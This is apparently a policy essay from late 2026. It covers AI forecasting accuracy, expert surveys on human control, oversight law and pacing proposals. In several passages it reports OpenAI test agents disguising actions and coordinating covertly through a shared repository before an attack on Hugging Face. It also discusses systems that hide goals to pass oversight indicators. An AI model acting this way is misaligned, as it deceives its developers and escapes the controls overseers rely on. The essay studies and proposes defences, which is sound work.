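The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve too slowly. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Leaders of AI companies came close but expected progress slightly too soon, as what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

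| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
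| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming competitions. Todd expected faster progress on both than most people did, but he still greatly underestimated it. He predicted that AI would reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came within three points of that score more than three years early. His only forecast that may have been too optimistic was that the leading AI companies' total revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

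Several of these misses share a cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. The new trend held, so those forecasts missed.

An earlier test had similar results, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates predictions that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But participants underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

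Some people have instead overestimated AI's effects. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that checks public statements against events, includes a commentator's incorrect claim that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. That claim was about AI's effects on society, not its test scores. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew the same distinction when he called past predictions roughly right on technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", as quoted in Wolfe (2026), *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*.

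Forecasters who expected slower AI progress were mostly right about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he sees none so far. The people who best foresaw the technology were therefore not always the best at foreseeing its consequences. Control depends on both what a system can do and how companies, courts and users respond.

### The dates 2047 and 2050

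The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them when a commercially available AI system would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

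Both dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Panellists first estimated the probability of this, and the median in each group was 80 percent. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance of the milestone at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. An expert who held all the median views would therefore put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance would reach 50 percent when the conditional chance reached 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, which on these figures would be in about 2057.

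The panel's short-term record suggests that these dates are too late. The survey also asked what length of software task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, with task length measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

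The median expert did not expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks until 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so AI would get there in autumn 2027 even if task length doubled only once a year. In another survey, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved that score on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

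AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that comes to only 4 percent for 2026. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

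It is harder to say how far to revise the 2050 forecast. A benchmark score rises with average performance, but the milestone requires AI to outperform leading professionals in every occupation. If AI did so everywhere except in family mediation, it would not yet have reached the milestone. Forecasters who were wrong by years about a coding test could therefore still be right about when AI will reach that level in the last few occupations.

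Nobody has tested them over such a period, either. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 2050 was more than 8,000 days away when the panel answered. The panel's record justifies planning for much earlier dates, though it gives little reason to believe in any particular one.

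### What experts expected about control

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, developers would design AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* reports that 56 percent of the 540 respondents answered no and 44 percent answered yes.

Many of those who answered no thought that powerful companies and governments had little reason to give people more control. Christopher Savage, a specialist in regulation, expected most systems to come from organisations that want to steer people's decisions. Others thought that people would give up control for convenience, or that the systems would be too complex for users to direct and that sometimes even their creators would not understand them. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people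 generally don't override a search engine's default settings, although they can.

Many others expected laws, social norms and public understanding to catch up with the technology, as they often had before. Marc Rotenberg, who leads an AI policy centre, predicted that the law would set high standards for human oversight and that systems that failed to meet them would be shut down. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, argued that if a system did not improve people's lives, they would not use it and the company could not sell it.

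Savage and Atkinson disagree partly about who the customer is. A driver who dislikes a navigation app can delete it, but a patient can't delete the program an insurer uses to refuse claims. The insurer bought that program and may like it because it refuses so many. Atkinson's argument therefore works much better for consumer products than for systems that institutions use on other people.

The split deserves little weight because the respondents were not a random sample. The organisers invited more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to pass the survey on, so at most about one in twenty of those invited replied. A random sample of 540 would have a margin of error of about four points either way, but Pew Research Center warns that these results describe only the people who chose to answer, and nobody knows how they differed from those who didn't.

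The 56 percent figure is the share of respondents who answered "no", not the probability of that outcome. If all 540 respondents had thought "no" just 51 percent likely, all of them would have chosen it. Some of the other 44 percent may have been expressing hope rather than making a forecast, since Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) describes them as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow control. The question also concerns how systems are designed, so a system with an easy-to-use override would count as allowing control even if nobody used it.

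Elon University's follow-up, *Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025), reports 301 experts' predictions of how AI would affect 12 human traits, including different aspects of control. For people's ability to act independently, 44 percent expected more negative change than positive and 29 percent expected the reverse (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Experts' views on being human in 2035*, 2025). For decision-making and problem-solving, 40 percent expected more positive change and 30 percent expected more negative change. Both predictions could come true, because someone who follows excellent advice may make better decisions but lose the habit of making them alone.

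The surveys do not show a trend. Kelleher (2018), *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, reported that 63 percent of Pew's respondents in 2018 were hopeful that AI would leave most people better off by 2030, but that question was mainly about welfare. In Anderson and Rainie (2026), *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, 56 percent of experts expected more advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The match with the earlier 56 percent is a coincidence. Because the question covered influence as well as control, the newer figure does not show how many experts expected humans to lose control.

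### Why control is harder to score

Nobody has agreed how to judge answers to the Pew question in 2035, whereas anyone with the answers can check a solution to a FrontierMath problem. Respondents did not agree on which decisions matter. In Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), Henry Brady gives bail and parole as examples of key decisions, while Andre Brock points to everyday choices that others make about people, such as whether a police officer stops a Black driver. SCETIST's date of 2037 was weaker for a similar reason, because it was vague about what to count.

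Asking people whether they feel in control would not solve this. In his essay in the Pew Research Center report, the futurist Jamais Cascio expected the most common situation in 2035 to be that people wrongly believe they are in control. They would choose freely from a menu, but the system would already have left out some options.

Forecasts about whether humanity will keep control of its future are hard to check because there will be only one outcome. If a meteorologist forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Humanity will reach 2035 only once, and a person who gave a loss of control a 30 percent chance and one who gave it 70 percent can both say afterwards that the result was always possible. Even a long record on other questions may not show whether forecasts on this one are reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts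 Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts were generally accurate but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a related objection to estimates of human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles people losing control of a superintelligent AI. The objection is persuasive about extinction but much less so about the narrow loss of control that worried SCETIST, because many banks, hospitals and insurers run autonomous systems. Forecasters could build a track record by predicting which of these institutions will be unable to correct a serious error next year.

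A warning can change the outcome. If the pessimistic 56 percent led a parliament to require human review, and people then stayed in control, their forecast would look wrong partly because lawmakers had believed it. Forecasts of what would happen under each policy avoid this problem in principle, but people have little experience of scoring them. AI programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, the programs of the time did significantly worse, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

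### Testing a scenario

Scenario writers can reply that accuracy is the wrong standard. The British government's current set describes five different futures for 2030. At most one can happen, so at least four would fail a test of accuracy, however good the work was. An unlikely scenario can also justify a cheap precaution. Suppose a hospital could spend £1 million to make sure its blood bank can work without software, and that this would save £30 million if the software failed. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 1 in 30, so a scenario that prompted it may have been useful even if the software never fails.

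But this standard can make a scenario impossible to test, because its writers can claim foresight if the failure happens and say they made people think if it doesn't. Participants who enjoyed the workshop will probably call it useful in either case. A government can replace one set of scenarios with another, as Britain did in 2026, without deciding whether the first was any good. The blood bank example also shows that usefulness depends on some prediction being roughly right, since the hospital should have spent the money on nurses if the real chance of failure was 1 in 300.

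Authors can meet the objection by putting checkable statements in their stories. *AI 2027* gave dates and revenue figures, which is why Todd could report that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. Scenarios about control could do the same with measurements like these:

| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Mix known errors into the decisions that reviewers check | Reviewers catch a falling share |
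| Overrides | Have an independent team re-examine decisions that reviewers overruled | Reviewers mostly overrule the system when it was right |
| Time to stop | Order a halt in an unannounced drill | Harm could spread before the system stops |
| Manual capacity | Run the service without the system for a day | Staff complete a shrinking share of the normal work |
| Change of goal | Time how long managers take to change what the system pursues | They need the supplier's consent, or cannot do it |
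| Appeals | Follow complaints from people the decisions affect | People with good grounds cannot get a decision changed |

The indicators are more informative together. If reviewers overrule a diagnostic program less often each year, the program may have improved. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they have probably stopped looking closely. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 planted errors one year and 25 of 50 the next. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two catch rates are about 67 to 89 percent and 37 to 63 percent, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

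Each scenario could then include a forecast. For a future like Transformation Economy, where systems behave well but people's influence fades, the forecast might be that reviewers at most hospitals will catch fewer than half of planted errors by 2029. For one like Augmented Growth, it might be that they will catch more than 80 percent. If hospitals automated nearly everything and their reviewers still caught 90 percent, the first scenario would need a better explanation of how people lose influence.

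Forecasters could also say in advance what they would conclude from such results, which would make it harder to reinterpret awkward ones later. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot survey, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what effects they would expect given various hypothetical findings about AI's ability to do AI research.

With 200 hospitals, there would be 200 results to score each year instead of a single result in 2035. They would provide less evidence than 200 independent tests if most of the hospitals bought the same software, because one flaw could affect all of those hospitals.

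Reviewers can be tested only on errors that somebody knows how to plant, though, and a drill can show only that a system stops when it has no reason to resist. A system that hid its goals, like the one in the British Take-Off scenario, might score well on every indicator until it acted. Forecasters could use the indicators to build a record of predicting common, partial losses of control, but a good record on those would not make their forecasts of a rare, total loss reliable.

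## Choosing policies before the outcome is known

Forecasters will need years to build a record of how often people lose control of autonomous decision systems, but governments have to decide now which systems to fund, license or restrict. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot tell how it will affect society. Once they can see its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

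A hospital in its first year of using a diagnostic program could cancel the contract and lose little more than the fee, but it would not yet know whether its doctors would forget how to diagnose patients without help. After ten years it might have good evidence that they had forgotten, but it might also have no doctors left who could take over from the program.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct and to look hard for signs of error. The hospital could have its doctors diagnose one patient in ten without the program, although this would cost money every year and look wasteful for as long as the program worked. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that governments will start too late if they wait until AI powerful enough to transform society exists, because the institutions to govern it take years to build.

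### Choosing the smallest regret

A government that cannot assign probabilities to possible futures can still compare policies by their regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, which the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the government picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

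The costs below are invented figures, in billions of euros, that include spending and damage in each of three futures like SCETIST's. The government can fund more capable autonomous systems alone, fund tools to oversee them as well, or restrict the systems' use.

| Policy | People keep pace | Autonomous systems dominate | Progress slows | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund autonomy alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
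| Also fund oversight | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Restrict autonomy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If autonomous systems dominate, restricting autonomy has the lowest cost, 3, so a government that funded autonomy alone, at a cost of 10, would have a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. If people keep pace, a government that restricted autonomy would have spent 6 unnecessarily. Funding oversight never costs more than 2 above the best policy for the outcome, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

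If the oversight tools fail and the cost of funding them in the middle column rises from 5 to 10, that policy's largest regret becomes 7, and restriction becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 6. Funding the tools remains the best choice as long as that cost stays below 9, so they don't have to be very good. If they prevent no damage at all, the government should not have funded them, because funding autonomy alone would have cost no more in any of the three futures.

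A government that trusted its probabilities could compare average costs instead. If the future in which progress slows is left out, funding oversight has the lowest average cost when the chance that autonomous systems dominate is between 29 and 67 percent. Below that range, funding autonomy alone does, and above it, restriction does. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so funding oversight would still be the choice under that rule even if everyone knew that the chance was one in a thousand.

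Adding a bad option to the list can also change which policy the rule picks, so an official who wanted restrictions could get them by proposing a ban that nobody would accept. Suppose the tools work poorly and funding them has a cost of 8 in the middle column. The largest regret of that policy is then 5, still better than restriction. The official then proposes a total ban that would cost 12 if people keep pace, 0 if the systems would otherwise dominate, and 5 if progress slows. The ban is the worst choice, with a largest regret of 12. But it lowers the best cost in the middle column to 0, which raises the largest regret of funding oversight to 8, and the rule now picks restriction.

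Whichever method a government uses, its choice of policy depends heavily on whether oversight works. For example, SCETIST's advice to support both autonomous systems and brain–computer interfaces resembles the middle policy only if the interfaces help people check the systems. A government can't test now how AI will develop over 20 years, but it can partly test oversight by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

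### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

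These duties are meant to help overseers know when to use their veto. But Article 14 requires only that the measures suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not set how many decisions each overseer may supervise or what share of errors they must catch. A bank could train two loan officers, give them a stop button and warn them about over-reliance, and they might still miss most of the wrong refusals.

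The Act's original start dates for Article 14 were 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act also exempts military systems and most research and testing before a system's release, so Article 14 was not written for cases like OpenAI's test in July 2026. Article 14 probably would not cover a program that settles insurance claims either, because the high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not claims.

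California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The biggest developers must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law helps the government notice a failure but gives it no general power to stop a dangerous model. Fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

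Loss of control counts as an incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents disguised some actions in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the company might have had to report them under this rule, though lawyers could dispute whether the risk had increased enough.

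The lead sponsors of three such state laws seem to agree that legislation like theirs is not enough. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the leading AI companies to slow down together and said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Limiting what a system can do

A government or company can also limit a system's power to do harm without knowing exactly how capable the system is or what it is inclined to do. In the Loss of Control Playbook, Stix and colleagues propose limiting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the task the system is used for and the setting it is used in. Affordances are the resources through which it can affect the world, such as an email account, and permissions determine what it may do with them.

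An electricity company might use an agent to schedule repairs. Because the stakes are high, the company would first work out what else could fail if the agent made a mistake. It would give the agent access to the repair calendar but not to the power station controls, which the agent doesn't need. The agent could read the list of engineers but not change their pay. If it began to pursue the wrong goal, it might schedule repairs badly, but it could not use the controls to cause a blackout.

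This protects people even if they don't understand the agent's reasoning, so it is a good answer to the worry raised in SCETIST. Stix and colleagues would go further and reject a few uses, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever their benefits. They also count AI research as a high-stakes setting, because AI could improve itself too fast.

The limits work only if the company knows what the system can reach. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI's agents first communicated through a software repository that their supposedly separate test environments shared. Nobody had intended the repository for that use.

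Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time. Restricting a system makes it less useful, so the pressure to relax the limits will grow as systems improve. More advanced systems might also persuade people to give them more access, or get around the limits themselves. Society could then reach what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because a system with the right goals can still malfunction. They think keeping such a system safe would take continuous monitoring, technical restraints and emergency plans for as long as it was in use.

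### The dispute over pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, in case that becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

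Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. They can avoid this only if each can see what the other is doing and cheating would leave a company worse off.

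Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then wrote two essays on how to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that are no better aligned than those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a vast network of hijacked computers.

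On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five elements of a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains what each would require. The failures in the last column follow from those requirements.

| Element | Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally | Nobody looks for dangers until release |
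| Testing and audits | Government or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block them | Companies judge their own products |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access similar to an employee's | Incidents stay hidden |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work | Models improve faster than people can study them |
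| Pacing | An agency blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching progress in safety | Capability grows faster than control |

The speed limit would matter most in an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company builds a model every four months, each with help from the last. A 90-day wait would lengthen the interval to seven months at most, or less if the company kept working with its older model. If the intervals were shrinking towards zero, the wait would keep them at 90 days or more. But if each model doubled the company's research ability, that ability could still grow about 16-fold in a year, which few overseers could keep up with. Amodei would let the agency extend the wait considerably, and the agency would probably have to do so in a real explosion.

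Some critics think the plan is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any rules for risk reports could stop an uncooperative company from gaming them. He also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

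David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the other side. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small firms cannot. For example, a $20 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.2% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

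The argument is weaker against a law that exempts small firms, such as the one Amodei proposes. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June, under which the rules would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But small models that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous, so a government has to decide how much risk to leave unregulated in order to protect competition.

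The American Conservative also complains about evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Such a contract gives an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting its client. This would be a good reason to have a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from an industry levy, but not to do without them.

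In September, Sacks had made a different argument, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, since they lead the field and need nobody's permission. Anthropic has partly done so by delaying the first stage of training its next model for at least six weeks. One company can legally slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Sacks dismissed that concern, yet he also suggested that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement might need legal protection.

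Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline the companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the EU already has strict liability rules, which start to apply on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim must show that a defective product caused the harm but need not prove negligence. This gives companies a good reason to prevent harm they could afford to pay for. The incentive is weaker for larger harms, because a company can lose only what it has. If a company worth $50 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $0.5 billion. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for roughly this reason.

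### What delay would cost

Delay has drawbacks even if every company obeys. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a six-month delay postponed treatments that would have saved 50,000 people. To save more lives than it lost, on average, the delay would have to cut the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can yet measure such a reduction, so people who agree about the value of every life can still disagree about the delay.

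A delay might also fail because rivals ignore it. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks said of China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Unlike Sacks, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

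The argument about China is strong against a long halt by one country, but much weaker against a delay shorter than that country's lead. It doesn't apply to rules that make a company's own systems more reliable. For example, an American hospital would gain nothing from a diagnostic program that ignored its doctors, no matter how fast Chinese hospitals adopted their own programs.

### What the United States and China agreed

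Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, saying that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

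Frudd and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* both base their accounts of the military agreement on Bessent's interview, and neither cites a written text. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Written terms would have to define "major" and "involved". An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour is involved in every decision, but has 36 seconds for each. Such formal oversight could leave the system making nearly all the decisions that matter. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, since a weapon that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not.

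The agreement could be useful if it leads to something more precise. It gives officials in both countries a reason to question a fully autonomous weapon, and it gives diplomats a sentence to build on. But both governments are preparing to compete. Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and in September its military had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

### How parliaments and security services see the risk

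In a public speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the agency needed to examine future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. The House of Lords Library quoted the speech in a briefing for members of Parliament's upper house before a debate in January 2026.

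McCallum treated loss of control as a contingency to prepare for, whatever its probability. This approach makes it easier to act early, but it also draws attention to dangers that resemble an enemy, such as a system that hides or escapes. MI5 is unlikely to investigate a hospital whose doctors have gradually stopped checking a diagnostic program, so a health regulator would have to look for that problem.

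The Library's briefing covered both kinds of danger. It reported that experts agreed AI systems of the time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, they would be able to. It also listed advice the British government had commissioned from RAND, including a shared definition of loss of control, protocols for raising the alarm and protection for whistleblowers. Britain had no law specific to AI when the briefing appeared, although the government had promised in 2024 to set binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By late November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

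American policy also depended mostly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want binding rules, but Trump opposes anything he thinks would hold back the industry.

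### Which observations should change policy

Politicians could avoid some of these arguments in a crisis by agreeing on triggers beforehand. A trigger specifies an observation, the action that should follow and the person who must take it. The principle has wide support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI companies, reports a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that companies should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The disagreement is over which capabilities count as sufficiently dangerous.

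Current proposals mostly leave that word undefined. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026). They warn that even well-aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", which is close to SCETIST's claim. Amodei wants an agency to set thresholds but suggests no values. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier OpenAI proposal and found that the thresholds, the methods for measuring them and the institutions to do the measuring were far less developed than the section on overriding state laws.

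More specific triggers could look like these:

| Observation | Who measures it | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's reviewers catch fewer than half of planted errors | Outside auditor | Health regulator | The program may only advise until the reviewers pass a new test |
| Stopping a trading program takes longer than its losses take to become serious | Financial regulator, in an unannounced drill | The same regulator | The firm must lower the program's trading limits |
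| Agents act outside the limits of a test | Evaluators inside the company | The company's head of security | The test stops until someone explains the breach |
| AI agents beat human researchers at every budget in a fixed research contest | Independent evaluators | The agency that sets waiting periods | Companies wait longer before using new models to build others |
| Reviewers catch over 90 percent of planted errors two years in a row | Outside auditor | Health regulator | The program may decide more cases alone |

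The thresholds are illustrative, and anyone setting real ones must allow for chance. Suppose a hospital's reviewers can catch 60 percent of errors and the auditor plants 50. The reviewers will catch fewer than half of them about 6 percent of the time, so about 11 of 200 such hospitals would fail by bad luck. Planting 200 errors would reduce the chance of a false alarm to less than 1 in 500. The larger test costs more, but an undeserved restriction would also cost the hospital money and make its staff doubt the next alarm.

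The person who must act also needs the authority and a reason to do so. A company's head of security may hesitate to stop a test that has cost millions, and a minister may hesitate to restrict a system that voters like. A government can make inaction harder by letting permissions expire. If a hospital's permission to use a program without a doctor's approval ended every 12 months, nobody would have to decide to withdraw it. To renew it, the hospital would have to show that its oversight still worked. Expiry would also offer some protection against a system that hid its goals, since it does not depend on anyone catching the system misbehaving. However, such a system might help the hospital qualify for renewal.

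A trigger for stopping a test when agents break its limits would have been useful in July 2026. Someone watching for unauthorised communication, with orders to stop the test, would have had more than two days to act before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest. If OpenAI is right that agents had already used such boards during training in May, the company could have had about two months' warning.
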